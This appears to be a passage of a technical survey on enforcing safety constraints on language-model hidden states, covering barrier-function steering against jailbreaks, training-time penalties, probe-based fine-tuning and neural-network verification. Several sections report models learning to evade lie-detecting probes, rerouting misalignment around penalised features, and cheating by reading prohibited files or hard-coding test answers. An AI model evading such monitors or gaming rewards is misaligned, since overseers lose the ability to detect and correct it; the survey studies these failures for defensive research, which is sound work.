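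Silvestre and colleagues prove that a suitable control exists if the toxicity score has a nonzero gradient everywhere except in the interior of the safe set, and if moving the first token can push the last token in any direction. They show that at any given state, almost every choice of attention weights meets the second condition. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that the weights that fail can differ from state to state, so a particular model could still have states at which the controller loses its influence. Similarly, for any fixed $y$, the number $w - y$ is nonzero for almost every $w$, but every $w$ has some $y$ at which it is zero. The second condition therefore has to be checked for the particular model's weights.

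Silvestre and colleagues ran no experiments and left controller design out of scope. Their theorem covers only one pass through the network. The model starts a new pass for each token it generates, and both $b$ and $\psi$ must be non-negative at the start of each pass.

### How BarrierSteer corrects a token

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to an existing model's hidden states at one layer, treating each token as a time step. Like SaP, its method, BarrierSteer, learns limits from labelled answers, but these limits can be curved, and it computes its correction with a formula.

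The labels come from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours that an attacker might try to elicit. Tran and colleagues used 320 for training and held out 80. They ran nine kinds of attack on each model, and a classifier marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They gave every token in an answer that answer's label, which produced about 2.75 million labelled hidden states per model, all from layer 20.

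The barriers are four small neural networks, $b_1$ to $b_4$, each of which maps a hidden state to one number. For Qwen2 1.5B they have 23.6 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{safe } h} \sum_{k} \big[-b_k(h)\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unsafe } h} \big[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\big]_+$$

As with SaP, safe states have to satisfy every limit, while unsafe states have to break only one, here by a margin of $\varepsilon$.

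During generation, the program computes the barriers for each new hidden state $h_t$. If none is negative, it leaves the state alone. Otherwise, it treats the change since the previous token, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, as the velocity that the model would have had without control. It then solves the quadratic program

$$\min_u \;\lVert u - (h_t - h_{t-1})\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b_k(h_t)\cdot u + \alpha\, b_k(h_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

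and continues from $h'_t = h_{t-1} + u$. With a single barrier $b$ whose gradient at $h_t$ is $g$, the solution is

$$h'_t = h_t + \frac{\max\big(0,\; -\alpha\, b(h_t) - g\cdot(h_t - h_{t-1})\big)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\; g$$

To use this formula with several barriers, the default version first merges them into one:

$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

This log-sum-exp function is a smooth approximation of the smallest $b_k$. It never exceeds the smallest $b_k$, so $B \ge 0$ guarantees that every barrier is non-negative, but it can be lower by as much as $\ln K/\kappa$. The HarmBench experiments use four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, so the difference there is at most 0.014.

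### What the theorem covers

Theorem 1 in the paper states that the chosen $u$ satisfies $\nabla B(h)\cdot u + \alpha B(h) \ge 0$. Under the local dynamics, a state inside the merged region therefore stays inside, and a violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its size at each step. The theorem assumes smooth barriers, which holds by design. It also assumes that the hidden state changes smoothly over one step and that the difference between consecutive states approximates this change well.

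The proof treats the update as a step from the current state $h_t$, whereas the algorithm takes the step from the previous state $h_{t-1}$. A linear barrier, $b(h) = w\cdot h + c$, shows what difference this makes. Since $h'_t = h_{t-1} + u$, and the program requires $w\cdot u \ge -\alpha\, b(h_t)$,

$$b(h'_t) = b(h_{t-1}) + w\cdot u \;\ge\; b(h_{t-1}) - \alpha\, b(h_t)$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the current state has $b(h_t) = -0.5$. If the previous state had a value of 0.2, the corrected state has a value of at least $0.2 + 0.005 = 0.205$, well inside the region. If the previous state was also at −0.5, the formula gives only −0.495, so the state remains outside. If the previous state was at −2, the current state is already a bigger improvement than the program requires, so the program leaves it at −0.5, although the bound in the proof would require at least −0.495.

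In effect, the correction cancels any fall in $b$ since the previous token and adds a small amount that depends on $\alpha$. For a linear barrier, this could keep a whole generation inside the region if the first state is allowed and $h_{t-1}$ is always the corrected version of the previous state. Whenever the new state is outside, the correction raises $b$ above its previous, non-negative value. A generation that starts outside can take a long time to recover. If the first state is at −0.5 and the model keeps producing states at −0.5, $b$ rises by 0.005 per token and takes 100 tokens to reach the edge.

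BarrierSteer's barriers are curved, so even this argument holds only approximately. The program takes the gradient at $h_t$ but uses it to predict the effect of a step from $h_{t-1}$, and the hidden states of two neighbouring words can be far apart. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction might not bring the state into the region.

The model computes each new token's state at layer 20 from the text and the earlier layers, so the state does not continue from its previous value as a car's position does. A correction at layer 20 can influence the next token's state at that layer only by changing which tokens the model picks. The dynamics $\dot{h} = u$ describe the edit correctly, because the program can set the state to any value, but they do not predict the next token's state.

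### Attack results and what they cost

Tran and colleagues tested four models on the 80 held-out behaviours. The nine "static" attacks in the table are of the same kinds as those used to produce the training data. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, appeared only in the evaluation. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Static, no defence | Static, SaP | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, SaP | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
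|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer blocked nearly all static attacks on all four models, but its defense against the adaptive attack ranged from excellent on Llama 2 to poor on Gemma 2. The adaptive attack's 53% success rate on Gemma has a standard deviation of 23 points across five runs. The paper lists $\alpha = 0.01$ for these results, but only the Qwen2 row matches that value in its breakdown by $\alpha$. The other three match $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama.

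SaP did much worse here than in Chen and colleagues' own tests, most of all against the adaptive attack on Llama 2. Tran and colleagues trained and tested on different behaviours, which is harder. They also used the same SaP correction weights for every model, whereas Chen and colleagues varied them by model. The table compares the methods under one protocol, so it may understate what a well-tuned SaP can do.

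Part of BarrierSteer's advantage comes from the correction itself. One experiment on Gemma used the barriers only to trigger an intervention, which either added a fixed steering vector or removed a fixed direction. Static attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time when the intervention added a vector and 12.5% when it removed a direction, compared with 0% for the full method.

The side effects were mostly small at these settings. Tran and colleagues used XSTest to measure how often the models refused safe requests, and this rate rose by between 0.6 and 4 percentage points. Scores on MMLU changed by less than 2 points. Scores on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, changed as little on three models, but on Qwen2 the score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The size of the correction probably doesn't explain much of this fall, because the score was also 13.0% with $\alpha$ ten times smaller. SaP and the two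 fixed-direction methods also scored between 12.4% and 13.1%. Something common to these test runs could be responsible, though a fifth method that edits hidden states scored 22.9%.

The choice of $\alpha$ involves a sharper trade-off. These are the results for Qwen2, in percent:

| $\alpha$ | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
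| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 | 7.3 |

Even the smallest $\alpha$ stopped nearly all static attacks. This may be because, as in the linear example, a correction can undo a large fall in $b$ however small $\alpha$ is. Stopping most adaptive attacks took a much larger $\alpha$, at which the model refused most safe prompts. On Gemma, a larger $\alpha$ didn't reliably help, and the adaptive attack's success rate stayed between 53% and 73% at every setting. Llama 2 had the best trade-off, with BarrierSteer raising over-refusal only from 41.6% to 43.4%. Adding safety reminders to its prompts also reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 2%, but raised over-refusal to 68%.

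BarrierSteer is also much faster than SaP. On Qwen2, it took 2.4 milliseconds to correct a token, compared with 191 for SaP with its usual 100 gradient steps. SaP took 140 milliseconds even with a single step, so the other 99 steps accounted for only about a quarter of its time in this benchmark. The difference is smaller over whole answers because only some tokens need correcting. Generating the answers to one set of prompts took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

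### Merging fourteen barriers

A designer who discovers a new kind of harm would like to train one more barrier and add it to the others. Tran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2 by training a separate barrier for each of the 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts. The unmodified model answered 22.77% of 1,120 held-out prompts harmfully. A single barrier reduced this to 4.74% on average across all categories, including those it was not trained on, and the 14 merged barriers reduced it to 0.86%. Merging linear probes instead of neural barriers reduced it to 2.89%.

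These results used $\alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, which make the corrections much stronger than in the main experiments. If all 14 barriers have the same value, the merged barrier $B$ is lower than that value by $\ln 14/0.01$, or about 264. For $B$ to be non-negative, the barriers would have to average at least 264, but raising their values above zero does not reduce the training loss. Unless the networks produce such high values anyway, $B$ is far below zero whenever the program intervenes, so the correction is large.

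The harmful rate rose as $\kappa$ increased and this offset shrank. It was 4.26% at $\kappa = 1$ and between 7% and 10% at higher values. Tran and colleagues attribute this to more of the constraints being taken into account when $\kappa$ is small. That may be part of the reason, but stronger corrections at small $\kappa$ would produce the same pattern.

They report neither over-refusal nor general capability for the merged barriers, and other results suggest that the barriers may have increased over-refusal and reduced capability. With the four HarmBench barriers and $\alpha = 1$, Qwen2 refused 77% of safe prompts. On Gemma, lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 1 at a fixed $\alpha$ reduced the MMLU score from 71% to 44%. The merged barriers can suppress harm across categories, but a model that refuses almost everything or writes nonsense also has a low harmful rate, so it is unclear whether the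 model remained useful.

### Adding a margin

A barrier function keeps the state inside the region but lets it come arbitrarily close to the edge. If the classifier or the correction is slightly wrong, the state may end up outside. Singh and colleagues (October 2026) address this problem for the continuous-time transformer of Silvestre and colleagues, again with a controller that moves only the first token.

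They want $b$, the distance between the toxicity score and its threshold, to stay above a margin $\varepsilon$. For this they use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without limit as $b$ approaches the margin, such as

$$V(b) = \ln\frac{b}{b - \varepsilon}$$

The controller has to satisfy

$$\dot{V} \le -\beta\,\big(V(b) - V(b_c)\big)$$

where $b_c$ is a target distance larger than $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. It cannot aim for $V = 0$, because this would require $b$ to grow forever, while a toxicity score cannot fall below zero.

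Their simulation uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $b_c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$. At $b = 0.2$, the penalty $V$ is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and its target is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Since $V$ falls by 5 per unit increase in $b$ there, the condition requires $b$ to rise at a rate of at least $2 \times 0.29/5 \approx 0.12$. An ordinary barrier condition would still allow $b$ to fall. The new condition also allows $b$ to fall when $V$ is below its target.

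The theorem guarantees that $b$ never falls below its starting value or $b_c$, whichever is lower. It has several conditions:

- The toxicity score is smooth. If it is not, the filter can use a smooth approximation. If the two scores differ by at most 0.03, for example, a margin of 0.1 for the approximation leaves at least 0.07 for the original.
- The state stays in a domain where the score has a nonzero gradient and the first token can push the last one in any direction. This excludes the least toxic states of all, because the gradient is zero at a minimum.
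- The state starts above the margin, and $b$ is not initially falling too fast. Below the target, it must already be rising fast enough. The theorem does not cover prompts that fail this test.
- The control has no size limit and changes continuously.

Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and a toxicity score that measured how far the second token pointed from a fixed safe direction. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold with either filter. The root-mean-square size of the control was 24.2 with the new filter and 0.43 with the ordinary one. When an adversary disturbed the control by up to 0.1, 18% of runs crossed the threshold with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the rates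 were 65% and 78%.

The comparison favours the new filter, because only it had to keep a margin. An ordinary barrier filter can also keep one if the designer lowers the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The simulation did not include that version, so it does not show how much of the improvement requires the new function.

### Continuous proofs and discrete steps

In 1.3% of the undisturbed runs, $b$ fell below the margin, which the theorem rules out. The theorem assumes that the controller updates $u$ at every instant, but the simulation computed $u$ at regular intervals and held it constant in between, so the condition held at each check but could fail before the next one.

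Suppose $b$ falls as fast as the barrier condition permits, so that $\dot{b} = -\alpha b$. In continuous time, a positive $b$ approaches zero without reaching it. But if a program holds the initial rate constant for an interval $\Delta t$, the new value is $(1 - \alpha\,\Delta t)\,b$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\Delta t = 0.6$, $b$ goes from 1 to −0.2, which is outside the region.

A program that updates in discrete steps can cross a curved edge even when the condition allows no movement towards it. Suppose the allowed region is the unit disc, with $b(x) = 1 - \lVert x\rVert^2$, and the state is on its edge at $(1, 0)$. Moving straight up leaves $b$ unchanged at that instant, so the condition permits it. A continuous controller would keep turning to follow the circle, but a program that holds the direction for an interval $\Delta t$ at unit speed arrives at $(1, \Delta t)$, which is outside the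 disc because $b = -\Delta t^2$.

Singh and colleagues expect the error between updates to be proportional to $\Delta t$ and suggest tightening the condition to compensate, but do not calculate by how much. They consider discrete updates a plausible cause of the breaches because their condition changes very steeply near the margin, but they have not yet tested this with shorter intervals.

Engineers can usually run a robot's controller more often, but a trained transformer has a fixed number of layers and no state between consecutive layers or tokens. Applying a continuous-time theorem to a real model therefore requires a bound on the error over whole layers or whole tokens, and none of these papers provides one for a trained language model.

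A discrete condition avoids the problem. If every corrected state satisfies

$$b(h'_t) \ge (1-\alpha)\,b(h'_{t-1}), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

then $b$ stays non-negative from the first allowed state onwards, because each value is at least a non-negative multiple of the one before. The program has to check this on the corrected state itself, without relying on the gradient's prediction. BarrierSteer could do so with the same final check as the one suggested for SaP, which needs no assumption about how one state leads to the next.

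## Applying the constraint during training

The methods described so far run alongside the model. They add computing time for every token, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the code that makes the corrections. If developers instead apply the constraint while training the model, the effect ends up in the weights, so the finished model runs at its usual speed and has no separate component to remove. However, the weights also adapt to the constraint, and training sometimes reduces the loss in a way that defeats the developers' purpose.

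### Changing a direction during fine-tuning

Much of this work is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, projects unwanted directions out of the hidden states during fine-tuning. If $v$ is such a direction with length 1, the later layers receive

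$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

When $v$ is projected out of $h$ during training, the loss doesn't depend on $v \cdot h$. Its gradient with respect to $h$ therefore has no component along $v$ and doesn't push the model to strengthen the concept in that direction. But once the projection is removed, $v \cdot h$ can take any value the new weights produce. The model may also have learned the same behaviour along a direction that the developers did not project out.

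Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction to a model's hidden states. Developers first compute a persona vector $e$ by subtracting the average hidden state under a "helpful" system prompt from the average under an "evil" one. They add $\alpha e$ to the hidden states during fine-tuning and stop afterwards. Suppose the hidden state starts with an "evil" component of 0, but the model would fit the training data best with a component of 3. Ordinary training would change the weights until they produced 3. If the developers add 3, the weights can keep producing 0, and the component is still 0 when the developers stop. If they add 5, training changes the weights to produce −2.

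*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with four harmful datasets. The paper compared it with a method that does not constrain hidden states but mixes in 5% ordinary training examples. These examples were chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the topic of the training data.

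| Training data | General, no safeguard | General, preventative steering | General, data mixing | Same topic, no safeguard | Same topic, preventative steering | Same topic, data mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

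Preventative steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average and data mixing by 94.3%. Steering also stopped the model from learning much of what three of the datasets taught. This is desirable when a dataset teaches bad legal advice, but it means steering limited more than the spread of misalignment. Penalizing any movement away from the original hidden states had almost no effect.

Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Without steering, training on math problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at $\alpha = 1$, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at $\alpha = 5$ it fell to 38%. The vector likely spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from, which can't happen in ordinary fine-tuning because the text is fixed.

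Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared preventative steering with steering at run time. They taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% when run-time steering brought hallucination back to its original level, but only to 79% when preventative steering did. Preventative steering also preserved general knowledge, as measured by MMLU.

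MMLU can miss other side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 91% to 6%, but the hallucination rate was still 70%. Fine-tuning on this data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, and the steering may mainly have counteracted that. When they steered against sycophancy, the same model complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, up from 42%, while its HarmBench result did not change. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs and did not reveal these changes. Each figure comes from a single run.

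### Penalising twenty features

A latent constraint can also become a term in the training loss. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with a copy that had become misaligned after training on bad financial advice. They looked for SAE features at layer 20 whose activation differed between the two. They kept 20 that passed a causal test, in which steering along the feature made the original model misaligned and steering the other way repaired the copy. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the added penalty

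$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\big[z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big]_+^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\big[z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big]_+^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model under training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The set $K^+$ contains the features whose activations had risen with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activations had fallen. A state adds nothing to the penalty unless a feature has moved from its base activation in the harmful direction, which is up for $K^+$ and down for $K^-$. The base activations depend on the text, so the allowed region does too.

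Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general prompts were misaligned after one pass through the data. The rate fell to 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and to 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave 3% misalignment with almost no extra incoherence. Across six kinds of training data, the same 20 features reduced misalignment by 93% on average at a moderate $\lambda$. The method gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not compare it with data mixing, which did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.

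Emergent misalignment is also less general than these experiments might suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers can often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

### Rerouting harmful states

Circuit breakers, which have nothing to do with circuits in the sense used here, were an influential early method. Zou and colleagues introduced them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They fine-tuned a model with one loss for harmful text and another for harmless text:

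$$\big[\cos(h_{\text{old}},\, h_{\text{new}})\big]_+ \ \text{ (harmful)}, \qquad \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}\rVert \ \text{ (harmless)}$$

The loss on harmful data reaches zero when the new state is at least 90° away from the state the original model would have had. This is meant to stop later layers from continuing a harmful answer. The loss on harmless data preserves the model's other behaviour, including its ordinary refusals. Leaving refusals out of the harmless data made the model more robust but less capable.

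The cosine ignores length, and the new states often became much longer, although the loss did not reward this. More importantly, the condition specifies where harmful states should not be, and training enforces it only on examples. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate for an attack that alters the input embeddings directly. Such an attack requires access to the weights, so the result may not carry over to users who can only enter text.

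### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Developers can also build the constraint into the architecture, so that the model has to compute its decision from concepts people chose. *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) does this for car insurance. Its model reads a description of an accident and classifies the insured driver as liable, partly liable or not liable. An insurer may need to show that such a decision rests on permitted grounds.

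Kenny and Shah started from BERT, a language model suited to classification. They had annotators mark eight concepts in 2,000 statements, such as "insured vehicle liable" and "claimant took defensive action". Each concept's prototype is the average vector of the passages marked with it. For each concept, the model takes the distance $d$ between the prototype and the closest sentence and converts it into a score, $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, which is high when the distance is small. The decision depends only on these eight scores. An expert set the sign of the weight between each concept and each verdict, and training could change only its size.

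The constraint lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 60.8%. On a public dataset of beer reviews, it lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 77.4%, making the average drop 7.3 percentage points. In a pilot study, eight claims adjusters took 110 seconds per statement with the model's help and 123 seconds without it, but that difference is too small to be conclusive with so few people.

The signs of the weights are guaranteed for every input, and training cannot change them. But this doesn't guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. The concept with the highest score matched the annotators' label only 46% of the time, though Kenny and Shah point out that the two groups of annotators agreed with each other only 61% of the time. A variant that let each sentence's vector include information from the surrounding text recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 66.3%, but its top concept was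 right only 20% of the time. Some of the variant's accuracy probably came from information unrelated to the concepts its scores were named after.

### Lowering the score without changing the behaviour

The main objection to training against an internal signal is that training can lower the score without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the pharmacy's designers penalise $h_1$, which at present measures advice to exceed a safe dose. Training might teach the assistant to stop giving the advice, or it might teach the early layers to store the same information in $h_2$ and the later layers to read it from there. The penalty falls to zero in both cases, but in the second the assistant still gives the advice and the designers can no longer use $h_1$ to detect it.

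BLOCK-EM shows something close to the second outcome. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the layers after layer 20 did not prevent this. Replacing the layer-20 state of each generated token with the original model's state removed the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other features there that could steer misalignment, and penalising them along with the original 20 kept the misalignment rate lower. The simplest reading is that training had rerouted the behaviour around the original features.

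The way a probe's score enters training affects the result. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, first added a fixed probe's score directly to the loss while training Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments. The gradient passes through the probe and changes the hidden states it reads. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, while toxic answers fell only from 38% to 35%. A newly trained probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.957, so the hidden states still contained information about toxicity.

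They then used the probe only to choose between answers, so no gradient passed through it. The original model wrote five answers per prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the one with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC was still 0.977. Choosing answers with a text classifier instead reduced toxic answers to 11%, but probes trained afterwards had an AUROC of only 0.770. All these results come from one random seed.

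*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) shows that choosing between answers does not always prevent evasion. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences that a lie-detecting probe had influenced. The reward was 1 for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie that the probe caught, and 2 for a lie that it missed. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, a random lie earns $2 - 3t$ on average, so indiscriminate lying earns more than telling the truth only when $t$ is below a third. But GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones, produced models that lied more than 85% of the time when the probe caught fewer than about 75% of lies, because it found the particular lies that the probe missed.

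DPO learns from answers written in advance, so it has less opportunity to discover lies that the probe misses. Deception under DPO stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced a mostly honest model, with 8% lies, when the probe caught 95% of lies. With a weaker probe, a strong penalty for departing from a reference model's output probabilities had a similar effect.

Later experiments also found both outcomes. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), models could win a number game by reading a prohibited file. Penalising an internal direction during reinforcement learning suppressed the cheating, and the effect carried over to chess. The original probe sometimes became less reliable, but refitted probes scored 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint. *The Obfuscation Atlas* used coding tasks where models could cheat by hard-coding test answers.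 Some models trained against a deception probe remained honest, while others learned to deceive without triggering it.

### Frozen models, held-out probes and gradients

One defence is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the finished text, so that training cannot change how the probed model represents the concept. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses this method to reward a model for correcting or retracting false claims, and reports 58% fewer hallucinations when the system also picks the best of 32 samples. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also used the original model's representations, and a model trained with GRPO still evaded it through wording alone. With the weakest penalty on departures from the reference model, the trained model's answers all followed one evasive template.

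Developers can also keep some probes out of training and use them as monitors. Wehner and Fritz found that these held-out probes added little, because probes retrained afterwards worked about as well. But retraining needs fresh labels. A text classifier can supply them for toxicity, but developers need lie detectors partly because they can't label every lie.

A further option is to constrain the gradient instead of the score. If $\Delta\theta$ is the planned change to the weights and $g$ is the gradient of the probe's score with respect to them, the program applies

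$$\Delta\theta' = \Delta\theta - \frac{g\cdot\Delta\theta}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

The update leaves the probe's score unchanged to a first approximation. Because training doesn't reward a lower score, it doesn't push the model to encode the concept in a form the probe misses. Concept ablation fine-tuning has the same advantage. But if the task rewards the unwanted behaviour, the model can still learn it along other directions. Small errors in the approximation can also add up over thousands of updates.

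### What still holds after training

Only constraints that remain part of the computation, such as Kenny and Shah's fixed signs, hold for every input by construction. A training penalty alone does not guarantee how the model will behave on new inputs, so developers have to prove a property of the final weights or estimate a failure rate by testing the finished model. A proof about the model before training does not apply to the trained model, because training changes the weights.

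Developers also have to measure how often the behaviour occurs and compare that with the results from both the old probe and a refitted one. If the old probe's scores have fallen but the behaviour is as common as before, and the refitted probe still detects it, training has changed the representation. If the behaviour has become rare and the old probe still detects the remaining cases, the training has probably worked. Tang and colleagues' results are a reason to include several safety benchmarks as well as a test of general ability.

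Anyone who uses the same signal at run time should also reset its limits. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), hidden states before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.960, but the similarity of their SAE features fell as low as 0.557. A limit on a feature can therefore become wrong even when the hidden states have barely moved. This also weakens one of Ustaomeroglu and Qu's arguments. They doubted that their features had changed meaning, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the hidden states well, but reconstruction can stay good even when the set of active features changes a lot.

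All these checks apply only to the set of weights tested. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment returned after a little further training without the safeguard, so developers need to repeat the checks whenever someone fine-tunes the model again.

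## Proving how the rest of the network behaves

A correction or a run-time check can establish that a hidden state $h$ lies in the allowed region $C$. In the pharmacy example this was not enough, because layer 11 restored what the correction had removed. Whether later layers can do this depends only on fixed weights, so a verifier can try to settle it. Designers first choose a margin $m(h)$ that is positive whenever the output is acceptable. It might be the score of the token that begins a refusal minus the highest score of any other token. They then want to prove that

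$$m(h) > 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in C$$

The proof is easier if the constraint acts late in the network. Mangal and colleagues had only one linear layer left to analyse, and their searches took seconds. But a constraint that close to the output does little more than a direct filter on the output scores would. A constraint at layer 20 of 32 can change more of the computation, though the verifier must then analyse the remaining twelve layers.

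### Exact solving and bound propagation

Exact solving suits networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, which compute $\max(0, x)$. Fixing which ReLUs have a positive input makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ cases. Solvers can rule out many of them together, but the problem is NP-complete (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), so the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025, *NLP verification*) apply the exact solver Marabou to text classifiers. Marabou first computes a range for every neuron, so it doesn't need to split cases for a ReLU whose input cannot change sign.

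Bound propagation relies on such ranges alone. Suppose the allowed region restricts $h_1$ to $[1, 2]$ and $h_2$ to $[0, 1]$, and the rest of the network computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad m = z - h_1 + 1.5$$

Plain interval arithmetic puts $h_1 - h_2$ in $[0, 2]$, so $z$ is also in $[0, 2]$. The smallest margin it allows combines $z = 0$ with $h_1 = 2$, and the largest combines $z = 2$ with $h_1 = 1$. The result is $[-0.5,\, 2.5]$, which proves nothing. But $z$ cannot be 0 when $h_1$ is 2, because $h_2$ is at most 1. Since $h_1 - h_2$ is never negative, $z$ equals $h_1 - h_2$, and the margin is

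$$m = h_1 - h_2 - h_1 + 1.5 = 1.5 - h_2$$

This lies in $[0.5,\, 1.5]$, so the margin is always positive. The intervals failed because they treated $z$ and $h_1$ as independent.

CROWN, a widely used method, keeps track of such dependence by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the original inputs. If a ReLU's input $x$ can range from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

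$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(x-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Every slope $\lambda$ in this range gives a valid bound, but some bounds are tighter. If we widen $h_2$ to $[0,\, 1.4]$ in the example, $h_1 - h_2$ can be negative. With $\lambda = 0$, the margin is at least $1.5 - h_1$, which can be as low as −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, it is at least $1.5 - h_2$, which is never below 0.1, so the proof succeeds. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

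Sometimes no slope is good enough. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ both range over $[0, 1]$, and let the margin be $1.2 - z - h_2$. The bound now depends on the upper line, $z \le (h_1 - h_2 + 1)/2$, which gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin. Branch-and-bound splits the problem at the ReLU. If $h_1 \ge h_2$, the margin is exactly $1.2 - h_1$. Otherwise $z = 0$ and the margin is $1.2 - h_2$. Both are at least 0.2, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN repeats such splits where necessary, uses each split's condition when computing the bounds, and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

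A complete verifier always reaches an answer if given unlimited time and memory. An incomplete one, such as CROWN without splitting, may return "unknown". Either kind can be sound, and designers can rely on any proof from a sound verifier.

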